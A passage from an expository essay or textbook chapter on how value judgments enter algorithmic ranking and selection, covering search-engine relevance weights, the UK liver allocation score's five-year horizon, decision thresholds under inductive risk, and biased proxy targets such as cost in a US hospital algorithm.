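| Weight on aboutness | Weight on popularity | Page (0.9, 0.2) | Page (0.5, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The order flips when the weight on aboutness passes 5/9, or about 0.56. The idea of relevance doesn't determine which side of 5/9 the weight should fall on, so the operator has to choose for some other reason, such as pleasing most readers, giving small publishers a chance or saving computing power. Phillips-Brown concludes that a search engine cannot rank pages by relevance alone.

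Giving both dimensions equal weight still requires somebody to decide how much popularity counts as one unit, and that decision can change which page wins. On the original scale, the popular page wins by 0.60 to 0.55. If the operator takes the square root of each popularity score, a common way to reduce the effect of very large numbers, the popular page's score becomes 0.84 and the other page's becomes 0.45. The other page then wins narrowly.

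The argument does not apply to every pair of pages. A page that scores 0.9 and 0.7 beats one that scores 0.5 and 0.2 under any positive weights, so relevance alone can put it first.

It also depends on the claim that some pages are incomparable. Phillips-Brown assumes this but acknowledges that some philosophers reject it. If they are right, one of the hurricane pages is more relevant than the other, or the two are equally relevant, even if nobody can tell which. An operator could then choose his weights as a best guess at how relevant the pages are, without bringing in any other value. He would still need evidence for his guess, and the obvious source is the judgment of assessors, who disagree.

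### Could the searcher's purpose or a lottery settle it?

One objection is that the weights depend on what the searcher wants. Phillips-Brown illustrates this with the bank robber Willie Sutton. When a priest in prison asked him why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. A would-be robber who searches for "Why did Sutton rob banks?" wants pages about the takings and the risks, while somebody with the priest's interests wants pages about Sutton's character. Perhaps each purpose settles the weights completely.

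Phillips-Brown grants that some purposes give a reason to prefer one result over another. But a child who types "hurricanes" out of curiosity has no particular aspect in mind, so her purpose gives no reason to prefer either a page on Katrina or one on how storms form.

Parry and colleagues' assessors provide evidence both for and against the idea that relevance depends heavily on the searcher's purpose. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one assessor imagined somebody worried about a sibling, and the other imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms. Their grades agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance, which supports this idea. But for "is cdg airport in main paris", both assessors imagined a searcher who wanted to know how far the airport is from Paris, and their grades agreed almost as little. They differed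 over pages that gave fares, or that said only that the airport was near the city. Imagining the same purpose did not lead them to the same grades, though one of them may simply have been wrong.

Search engines also have to guess a user's purpose from a few words. Verhoeff and colleagues proposed an early solution, ranking each document by how likely the people who issue a query are to find it relevant. If 80 percent of people who type "jaguar" want the car, cars come first. This may be sensible, but putting the majority's wishes ahead of those of a zoologist looking for the animal is also a value judgment.

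Another objection is that an operator who picks at random among the possible weightings favours nobody. Phillips-Brown replies with an example in which no single draw can give both the candidates and the parties equal chances. A newspaper can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws one of the six names, every candidate has the same chance, but the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it draws a party first and then a name, the parties have equal chances, but each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican only one in eight.

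The same thing happens with the two pages in the table. A coin toss gives each page a 50 percent chance of coming first. If the operator draws the weight on aboutness at random between 0 and 1, the page that is stronger on aboutness comes first 44 percent of the time, because it needs a weight above 5/9. Both methods are random, and the operator needs a reason to prefer one.

### Complementing relevance and overriding it

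Phillips-Brown distinguishes two ways outside values can affect a ranking. A value *complements* relevance if it helps set the weights where relevance doesn't determine them. It *overrides* relevance if it puts a less relevant page above a more relevant one. An operator can't avoid using values to complement relevance, so critics should ask which value he used and which pages rank lower because of it, rather than object that a value was used at all. Overriding is avoidable, because the operator can rank the more relevant page higher.

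Saving money can be a complementing value, as when an operator chooses one set of weights because it needs less computing power. Phillips-Brown would ask whether that is a legitimate reason and how it affects the results. For example, if Black-run businesses tend to be less popular than white-run ones, a heavy weight on popularity will push Black-run businesses down the page.

The table suggests a test for whether another value has overridden relevance. If an engine ranks a page that scores 0.5 and 0.2 above one that scores 0.9 and 0.7, no positive weights can produce that order, so either the engine has measured something badly or another value has overridden relevance. An operator could still pass the test on each query by changing the weights, stressing aboutness when his own page is strong on it and popularity when it isn't. An auditor would notice this only by comparing many queries.

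Google Shopping is Phillips-Brown's main example of overriding. Adam and Shivaun Raff founded Foundem, a British price-comparison site, in 2005. On 26 June 2006, Google changed its algorithm, and Foundem fell from the top three results to somewhere in the seventies, although Yahoo and Microsoft still ranked it near the top. The Raffs later started a campaign for "search neutrality", and Foundem was one of the rivals in the case that led to the EU's 2017 fine.

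The rankings at Yahoo and Microsoft are only weak evidence, since those companies may have used other weights. The European Commission had a better argument, because it found that Google demoted rival comparison services but not its own. No way of weighting aboutness against popularity would justify exempting one company's pages. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024. Google could still say that shoppers find its own listings more useful, but that would be a claim about relevance in Cooper's sense, which assessors could test without knowing who owned each page.

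The Holocaust query is harder to classify. Phillips-Brown argues that the Stormfront page was relevant. If that is right, and Google aimed only at relevance, then Google put truth ahead of relevance when it demoted the page, and most people would welcome that. If Google instead aimed at results that are both relevant and true, demoting the page served its aim rather than overriding it.

But Phillips-Brown calls the page relevant because its topic matches the search. Cooper counted a source's credibility towards a document's usefulness, and a neo-Nazi group has no credibility on this subject. Sperber and Wilson later specified that only worthwhile effects, such as true conclusions, count towards relevance, so a page doesn't become more relevant by leading its reader to a false belief. On either account, the page was a poor result from the start, and demoting it corrected an error about relevance.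 Google's 2016 defence that its algorithms calculate relevance therefore depended on a narrow definition of the word.

Gillespie's *The Relevance of Algorithms* argues that the definition of relevance matters because people now turn to algorithms to find out what they need to know, as they once turned to experts or scripture, and these systems therefore help to certify what counts as knowledge. Gillespie adds that there is no independent measure of the most relevant results for a query, so engineers have to decide which results look right. Test collections don't supply such a measure either, because they contain the judgments of people whom somebody chose and instructed.

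Google's spokesperson said in 2016 that a high ranking did not mean endorsement. The company never claimed that the Holocaust didn't happen, but when a reader asked whether it did, the first result was a Stormfront page denying it. Gillespie's essay does not measure how many readers treat a top ranking as a sign of reliability, and the number probably varies with the query. Somebody who types "BBC" can see at once whether the first link is right, but a pupil who has never heard of Stormfront can't check its page so easily, and she may have searched because she had no other way to tell what was true.

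## Need, merit, risk and benefit when choosing among people

An invented school can pay for one pupil to have a private tutor, and four pupils want the place.

| Pupil | Years behind in reading | Mark in mathematics | Chance of leaving school early | Chance with the tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 35 | 50% | 45% |
| Ben | 0 | 90 | 5% | 4% |
| Cara | 2 | 50 | 80% | 78% |
| Dev | 1 | 60 | 40% | 20% |

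Ana has the greatest *need*, because she is the worst off without help. Ben has the most *merit* if the tutor's job is to coach a mathematics team. Cara has the greatest *risk*, which is the probability that a particular bad thing will happen to her. Dev would get the greatest *benefit*, which is the difference that the help makes. The tutor would cut his chance of leaving early by 20 percentage points, compared with 5 for Ana, 2 for Cara and 1 for Ben. A head teacher who says that the place should go to "whoever needs it most" could mean Ana, Cara or Dev.

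Philosophers have defended need as a ground for selection in its own right. Bernard Williams argued in *The Idea of Equality* (1962) that the proper ground for distributing medical care is ill health, so a system that gives care to whoever can pay distributes it on the wrong ground. But it may be impossible to help the sickest person. Some health economists therefore define need as the capacity to benefit. By that definition, oddly, a dying patient whom no treatment would help has no need at all.

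Utilitarians hold that only the total benefit matters, so they would choose Dev. Derek Parfit described a view between the two, now called prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A prioritarian might choose Ana, but only if each percentage point for Ana counts for more than four for Dev. Choosing Cara would require each of her points to count for more than ten of Dev's. Prioritarianism doesn't specify how large these weights should be, so the school would have to choose them, just as a search engine's operator has to decide how to weigh popularity against aboutness.

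### Merit depends on the post

Merit is easy to confuse with *desert*. Joel Feinberg, who wrote the standard modern account, held that a person deserves something because of a fact about that person, typically something they have done. A nurse who worked through an epidemic may deserve a promotion, while a colleague who was on leave at the time would run the ward better. The hospital will promote the first nurse if it wants to reward past service, and the second if it wants a well-run ward.

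Merit in the sense of suitability also changes with the job. The mathematician whom the donations university rejected had the most merit for a degree in mathematics, but she may have had very little for the rowing team. Amartya Sen's essay *Merit and Justice* (2000) argues more generally that people count an action or ability as meritorious because of the good it does, so what counts as merit depends on their idea of a good society. In a country where people care a great deal about reducing poverty, a medical student who will work in a poor district has more merit than one with slightly better marks who won't.

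Norman Daniels, in *Merit and Meritocracy* (1978), based claims of merit on productivity and pointed out that the person who is best at a job may not be the best one to give it to. In his example, Jack and Jill both prefer job A to job B, and Jill is better than Jack at both. Suppose Jill would produce 10 units a day in A and 9 in B, while Jack would produce 8 in A and only 3 in B. Together they produce 13 units if Jill gets job A and 17 if Jack does. If merit matters because of what people produce, Jill's greater ability doesn't by itself give her a claim to job A. A hiring system that scores applicants for one post at a time would still give it to her. Daniels also denied that a good claim to a job settles how much the job should pay.

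### The people at greatest risk may gain least

Many selection systems rank people by risk and then offer help to those at the top. If the school did this, it would give the tutor to Cara. Tutoring 100 pupils like her would keep 2 more in school, while tutoring 100 like Dev would keep 20 more. Even if the school predicted risk perfectly, choosing pupils this way would keep only a tenth as many in school as it could.

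Risk is popular partly because it is easier to estimate than benefit. A school's records show which pupils left early. To estimate benefit, the school has to compare what happens to a pupil with a tutor to what would have happened without one, and it can observe only one of the two. The usual solution is to assign tutors by lottery and compare the groups. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a general result from earlier research on such problems: when the budget is limited, the best policy is to rank people by the predicted effect of the treatment and treat them in that order until the money runs out.

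Their own work is about a different gap between a good prediction and a good result. An alert from a model usually only prompts someone to ask for help, and the service may have too few places or too many. Suppose that 100 people each have a 10 percent chance of asking for a service, which rises to 60 percent if the system flags them. Their scores for how valuable the service would be to them are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the system ranks them perfectly. Flagging the top 40 produces 30 requests on average, so if there are 40 places, 10 stay empty. Flagging the top 60 instead would raise the combined score of those served from 21 to 26.

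If there are only 10 places and the service fills them at random from the requests, flagging fewer people is better, because otherwise people with middling scores take places from those with high scores. The best number to flag is about 30, but this raises the average score of the people served only from 0.70 to 0.71. In both cases, the best threshold depends on the number of places and how people respond, which a test of the model's accuracy doesn't measure.

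The same reasoning affects which model to buy. The *AUC* (area under the curve), a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who has the condition than to a random person who doesn't. It gives equal weight to every threshold, but a hospital with few staff will only use a high one. A model may have a good AUC because it separates low-risk patients from medium-risk ones, but that doesn't help the hospital find the few patients at highest risk. Chan and colleagues ran a simulation based on data from eight New York hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model with an AUC of 0.806 could outperform one with 0.826 by as much as 22.8 percent when each used its own best threshold.

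That figure is the largest gap in a simulation, and the more accurate model can be the worse choice only if it does worse at some thresholds and better at others. The comparison is also limited because, for conditions that a patient either has or doesn't have, Chan and colleagues count only how many patients who truly need care receive it. Reaching Cara therefore counts as much as reaching Dev if both would have left school. A hospital that followed their advice would choose its model and threshold better, but it would still need to know whom the treatment helps.

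### How the UK decides who gets a liver

The UK's scheme for allocating livers uses a score that is supposed to measure benefit but mostly measures need. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs the scheme, introduced it in March 2018. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that NHSBT previously offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre ranked its own patients by estimated need. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims of the change as more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

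When a liver becomes available, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each suitable patient. NHSBT defines it as a difference:

score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years without a transplant

Survival here means the average number of days a patient is likely to live during the next five years, so neither figure can exceed about 1,826. A patient expected to live 1,600 days with the liver and 300 without it scores 1,300. NHSBT offers the liver to the patient with the highest score, then to the next if that patient's surgeons decline.

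NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor that go into the calculation, including both their ages. It also sets out exceptions. "Super-urgent" patients come before everyone else, in order of waiting time. Patients with certain less common conditions have a separate list, also in order of waiting time, and a random draw sends 10 percent of the livers that reach this stage to that list. When a donor has died because the heart stopped, NHSBT offers the liver to a transplant centre, whose doctors choose the patient. The scheme therefore combines benefit with urgency, waiting time and a lottery, and for some livers with clinical judgment.

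### How five years can hide a lifetime

Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, found that patients aged 25 to 49 had much lower benefit scores than patients aged 60 or over, even though younger patients have more years to gain. The two groups were equally ill on the usual blood-test measures. The researchers calculated the scores using the records of 1,808 patients from the Edinburgh transplant unit who were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list, and filled in the other facts with realistic made-up data.

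| Median figure | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The groups' predicted survival differs by about 600 days without a transplant and by only 26 days with one. Most patients of any age survive the first five years after a transplant, and the calculation ignores everything after that. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that survival after the transplant hardly affects the ranking, and that the score mostly reflects how soon a patient will die without a transplant.

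The table illustrates the effect of the horizon with two invented patients, George, who is 65, and Hana, who is 30. It gives the years each can expect to live within three different periods.

| Period | George without | George with | George's gain | Hana without | Hana with | Hana's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 1.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Ten years | 1.0 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.9 | 8.7 | 5.8 |
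| Lifetime | 1.0 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 3.0 | 30.0 | 27.0 |

George gains more over five years, but Hana gains more than twice as much over a lifetime. With these figures, George would still rank first over ten years, because most of Hana's extra years come after that.

NHSBT lacked longer-term data when it set up the scheme, according to PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), and nobody seems to have chosen five years because they thought later years didn't matter. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the cap would underestimate what younger patients gain. Narayanan and colleagues quote the warning, in which the group also objected that younger patients "have not yet had the chance to live their lives". That is an argument for giving priority to people who have lived the fewest years, and it would favour Hana even if she and George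 stood to gain the same number of years.

A lifetime horizon would also be controversial, because it would push most older patients down the list. Stanford HAI describes a 2008 proposal for allocating kidneys in the United States that would have maximized years of life by always putting younger patients first. Someone who cares mainly about need would pick George whatever the horizon, since he will probably be dead in a year.

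The cap explains only part of the age gap. Even within five years, predicted survival without a transplant is far shorter for older patients than for equally ill younger ones, and Attia and colleagues suspect that the waiting-list data are biased. The selective labels problem is probably one difficulty here too, because patients leave the list when they receive a liver and nobody finds out how long they would have survived without it.

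### What the scheme has achieved, and what NHSBT has changed

The strongest claim against the scheme is an exaggeration. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHSBT replied that over three years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score, and another 285 through other routes. These figures show that young patients could score high enough, but we can't judge whether 133 is a fair share without knowing how many young patients were waiting.

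Trivedi also said that patients found the age gap particularly unfair because younger people are often born with liver disease, while older people more often develop it through drinking. This is an argument about what patients deserve. NHSBT includes the type of disease in its calculation, but only to predict survival, so whether patients are to blame for their disease does not itself affect their score.

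The evidence on deaths is not clear-cut. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the old one, but they suspect the reason is better measurement of need, or the move from regional lists to a national one. In NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, 10 to 11 percent of patients who joined the list before the change died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Among those who joined afterwards, the figure varied between 6 and 12 percent, depending on the year. The pandemic disrupted the scheme during part of this period, and comparing different years can't separate the effect of the score from other changes in medicine.

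NHSBT has corrected one serious error. The original formulas predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it, and for about three years cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. The developers had fitted separate formulas to two groups of patients, so the mistake was hard to spot in either formula alone. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020) records concern about how few offers these patients were getting. NHSBT updated all the estimates in October 2022, and in May 2023 it also stopped considering whether a patient without cancer was in hospital.

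Neither change removed the five-year limit. A 2025 draft review of the scheme went further, and PSC Support's *NLOS* describes its recommendations. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease usually diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties. The review proposed a score based on need, defined more broadly than the risk of death and possibly including quality of life. It also recommended that age not enter the score without adjustment and that patients be able to appeal. PSC Support welcomed this because some of its members spend years on the list, too ill to live normally but not close enough to death to score highly.

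If NHSBT adopts a score based on need, it will have openly dropped benefit, the criterion the Transplant Benefit Score is named after. Equally ill patients of different ages might then score about the same, but Hana's extra decades would still not count. According to NHSBT's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025), its statisticians were still examining the effects of the recommendations in November 2025.

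### Can a scientist avoid choosing a threshold?

Each liver goes to the highest-ranked patient who can take it, so NHSBT doesn't have to set a minimum benefit. But when a child-protection agency receives a report about a family, it must decide whether the risk is high enough for a visit. Philosophers of science have argued about a similar decision since the 1950s.

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists make value judgments as part of their job, because the job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide whether it is strong enough, and in Rudner's view that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

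Phillips-Brown compares Rudner's case with his own argument about search engines. The aim is truth in Rudner's case and relevance in Phillips-Brown's, and in both the aim leaves open a choice that has to be made using some other value.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that the same batch of vaccine might be for children or for animals, so a laboratory can't decide for every use whether the evidence of safety is strong enough. It can, however, give both customers the same probability that the vaccine is safe.

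Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90 percent has still accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is 90 percent. I don't find this convincing, because a person can be 90 percent confident of something without first accepting a theory about her own confidence. Heather Douglas gave a better answer in 2000, using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists had to decide which slides of rat liver showed tumours, and they disagreed about the borderline ones. A pathologist classifying a doubtful slide risks either a false alarm or a missed tumour, and has to make that decision before anyone calculates a probability. *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence* likewise argues that weighing errors is part of formulating the evidence itself.

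*How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* argues that nobody has refuted Jeffrey or Isaac Levi, who objected that deciding how to act requires value judgments but deciding what to believe does not. Even if they are right about science, visiting a family is an action, so somebody has to make a value judgment about how high the risk must be to justify a visit. Their view supports a sensible division of work, in which the model's developers report that the risk is 23 percent and the agency is responsible for how it responds. But Douglas's point is that the 23 percent may also depend on value judgments, because social workers had to decide which doubtful cases in the old files to record as abuse.

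### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a child is being abused, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Flagging the family has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not flagging it has one of p × M. As in the foster-care example, the threshold is the probability at which the two are equal, so the agency should flag the family when

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, so it is the same as for returning a foster child. It is 50 percent if the two are equally bad and 10 percent if a miss is nine times as bad.

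Suppose an agency receives 1,000 reports. The risk is accurately estimated at 60 percent in 100 of them, 20 percent in 300 and 5 percent in 600.

| | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Families flagged | 100 | 400 |
| False alarms | 40 | 280 |
| Misses | 90 | 30 |
| Total cost if a miss is as bad as a false alarm | 130 | 310 |
| Total cost if a miss is nine times as bad | 850 | 550 |

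The higher threshold produces 130 mistakes and the lower one 310. An agency that only wanted to minimize mistakes would choose 50 percent, which treats leaving a child with an abuser as no worse than an unnecessary visit. We can also infer how an agency weighs the two errors from its threshold. If it flags families above 20 percent and has enough staff to visit them all, it is acting as if a miss were four times as bad as a false alarm, and a critic can ask whether the agency believes that.

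The harms are hard to quantify. An unnecessary visit may frighten a family or lead to a wrongful separation. When staff are short, it also takes time that another child needed, so F depends partly on the agency's budget.

The rule also treats risk as if it were benefit, because it assumes that a visit always prevents the harm. If a visit prevents only a fraction e of the abuse, a miss counts only for the harm that the visit would have prevented, and the threshold becomes F / (F + e × M). With misses nine times as bad and visits that work a third of the time, the threshold rises from 10 percent to 25 percent. The 300 families with a risk of 20 percent would then no longer get a visit, although their children would be in as much danger as before.

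## Measuring one thing in place of another

An agency that visits every family whose estimated risk of child abuse is above 10 percent has to train its model on past cases. Its files contain only signs of abuse, such as a social worker's finding, a court order, or a second phone call about the same family. These records miss some abused children and include some harmless families several times, perhaps because a neighbour dislikes them. If the model puts a family's risk at 23 percent, that is the chance of a certain kind of entry in a file rather than the chance of abuse.

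Other selection systems have the same problem, because organisations mostly record outcomes for their own purposes. A hospital records charges because it has to send bills, but it doesn't record which patients needed more help than they got.

*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) describes two steps. First, people choose a function, g, that turns recorded outcomes into a target variable, Y, which stands in for the construct they want to measure, Y*. Then a training procedure finds a formula, f, that predicts Y. Developers can test f on past cases they held back, but they can't test g that way because the data don't contain Y*. A system with a good f and a bad g will therefore pass the usual tests.

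### How social scientists test a measure

Psychologists and political scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and social status. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply their methods to computer systems, beginning with the simple case of height:

recorded height = true height + error

If measurement errors are random, the average of many readings will be close to the truth. But on dating websites both men and women exaggerate their height, and men exaggerate more. Averaging a million profiles wouldn't remove that error, and a researcher who relied on them would overstate the difference between the sexes. A proxy can also misstate the difference between groups if its errors are larger for one group than for another.

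Many US school districts score teachers with "value-added" models, which use changes in pupils' test results as a proxy for how effective the teacher is. This example helps explain Jacobs and Wallach's main tests.

The first test is *reliability*, or whether a measure gives the same result when nothing has changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have improved that much. The UK's Universal Credit benefit had a similar fault. If an employer paid someone £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April, the system could count both as one month's wages and cut the benefit. Moving the start of the month by a few days would have changed the income counted.

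A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing, so the other tests concern *validity*. One is whether the measure covers everything it is meant to measure. Students' test results leave out much of what teachers do. COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition includes false arrests and omits crimes that led to no arrest.

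Another test is whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same construct. Sarah Wysocki received a low value-added score although her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents praised her work. Agreement is reassuring only if the other measures are sound. COMPAS scores would probably match those of any other program that relies on arrests. The same caution applies to language models that grade search results, because much of the evidence that they do it well is their agreement with human assessors. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's framework to examine language models as judges.

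A good measure should also predict related facts that played no part in constructing it. Taller people tend to weigh more, so a set of height readings with no relation to weight would be suspicious. Testing a model on held-back cases is different because it shows only whether f predicts Y.

Finally, the measure should work equally well for all groups. One value-added system, EVAAS, consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more pupils who were poor, non-white or still learning English. Jacobs and Wallach think this is far more likely to reflect social inequality than better teachers avoiding those schools.

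"Equally well" has more than one meaning, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A program flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 12 reoffend. In both groups, 60 percent of the people flagged reoffend. But the program wrongly flags 40 percent of the people in the first group who would not reoffend (20 of 50), and 10 percent in the second (8 of 80). When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program like COMPAS can't equalise both the share of flagged people who reoffend and the rates of error. Jacobs and Wallach regard the choice between them as a choice of values. And if both measures are calculated from arrest records, neither can be used to detect faults in those records.

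### A health programme that ranked patients by cost

The best-documented case of a bad proxy comes from US hospitals. Many run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide whom to consider. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used tool. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year.

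The hospitals wanted to select the patients who would benefit most, and they assumed these were the patients with the greatest need. The same assumption would give the school's tutor to Ana or Cara instead of Dev. The program's developers then used cost as a proxy for need. The program took one year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, and predicted the patient's total medical spending for the next year.

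Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers then compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. If the score, R, means the same for both groups, their average health, Y, should be equal:

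E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes and more severe anaemia than white patients with the same score.

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same medical costs. In the top 5 percent of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. So the program predicted cost, as its developers had trained it to do. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so Black patients tended to be sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting transport or time off work,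 mistrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors.

A better cost forecast wouldn't have helped. Of two equally ill patients, one might see specialists and cost $12,000 a year, while the other can't easily reach a clinic and costs $9,000. A perfect forecast would rank the first patient higher. The usual checks couldn't reveal the problem because they compared predicted costs with actual costs. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten leading programs, including this one, it also judged their accuracy by cost.

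### What changing the target did

To estimate how many patients the fault affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a corrected list. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, the study's best-known figure. A retrained program would not achieve this result, because the simulation used each patient's actual health in the year that the program was trying to predict.

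In a separate experiment, the researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the data, changing only the target, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent. "Avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Model's target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
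|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model on chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it selected. The patients selected by each model account for almost the same share of avoidable costs, which are arguably the costs that matter most here, since these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises. A hospital that compared the models only on avoidable costs would see hardly any difference, although the models select noticeably different patients.

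The program's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the company tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. They hoped to include such improvements in a future version, but the 2019 paper doesn't report that any hospital had adopted one. The evidence for the remedy therefore comes from tests on past records, which didn't change anyone's care.

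The patients' records are confidential, so Obermeyer and colleagues released an artificial dataset that imitates them, which later researchers have reanalysed. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) found that cost misclassifies patients at different rates depending on whether they were in the programme, but concluded that this was unlikely to affect the main results. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) compared two models that differed only in whether they were trained to predict cost or health. Predicting health reduced the gap by an estimated 0.47 chronic conditions, among patients who had 1.35 on average.

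Some hospitals may have only cost to train on. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) argues that they can sometimes do better by giving the model less information. For example, if people who live far from a clinic use it less, distance helps to predict cost, but including it also lowers the scores of ill people who live far away. Removing distance would make the cost forecast worse but might improve the ranking by illness.

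### The outcome under equal care

The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too, since a condition is recorded only if somebody diagnoses it. The Black patients in the study had more recorded conditions than the white patients but fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year compared with 4.9. If fewer visits meant that doctors missed more of the Black patients' illnesses, the true gap in health at equal scores was larger than the study found.

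*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) cites an estimate that 29 percent of Americans with diabetes and no health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16 percent with insurance. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people in each group have diabetes. The records will show 71 cases per 1,000 among the uninsured and 84 among the insured. A model that predicts diagnoses perfectly will then rate the uninsured as healthier, and a clinic that uses it to decide whom to screen will miss more of the people who most need it.

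Telling the model which group each patient belongs to doesn't solve this. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts diabetes diagnoses from age, weight and race. When the researchers also counted cases found by blood tests, they saw that the model had underestimated the risk for all patients, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

Anyone who knows what share of cases goes undiagnosed can correct for it. In the example, dividing 71 by 0.71 and 84 by 0.84 gives 100 for both groups. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models* uses a more elaborate version of this idea, and its corrected model predicted diabetes better than ordinary regressions on diagnoses. But the undiagnosed shares, 29 and 16 percent in the example, have to come from outside the clinic's records, for instance from a survey that tests people's blood.

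Treatment can make recorded outcomes a poor measure of risk, even when every record is correct. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, describes a 1990s model, trained on records from hospitals around Pittsburgh, that linked asthma to a low risk of dying from pneumonia. The link was real, because doctors treated asthmatics with pneumonia so aggressively that fewer of them died. Suppose that 20 percent of asthmatics would die with ordinary care and 5 percent with intensive care, while 10 percent of other patients would die with ordinary care. If the asthmatics receive intensive care and the others receive ordinary care, the records will show death rates of 5 percent for asthmatics and 10 percent for everyone else. A hospital that then reserved intensive care for patients with the highest recorded risk would deny it to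 asthmatics, even though their recorded risk was low because they had received it.

Tal calls this *target specification bias*. The doctors want to know what would happen if all patients received the same care, but the model predicts what happens under the care they actually get. Tal argues that more accurate records tend to make the bias more pronounced, because it comes from real effects of treatment. He recommends following the method scientists use to judge a clock's accuracy, which is to work out what the clock would show without outside disturbances. For pneumonia, that means using medical knowledge to estimate deaths under equal treatment.

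### How people choose a target

Employers have even more freedom than hospitals in choosing a target. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that a company that chooses punctuality may put people with an immigrant background at a disadvantage, even if they are better at other parts of the job, because people who are poorer and live further from work are late more often.

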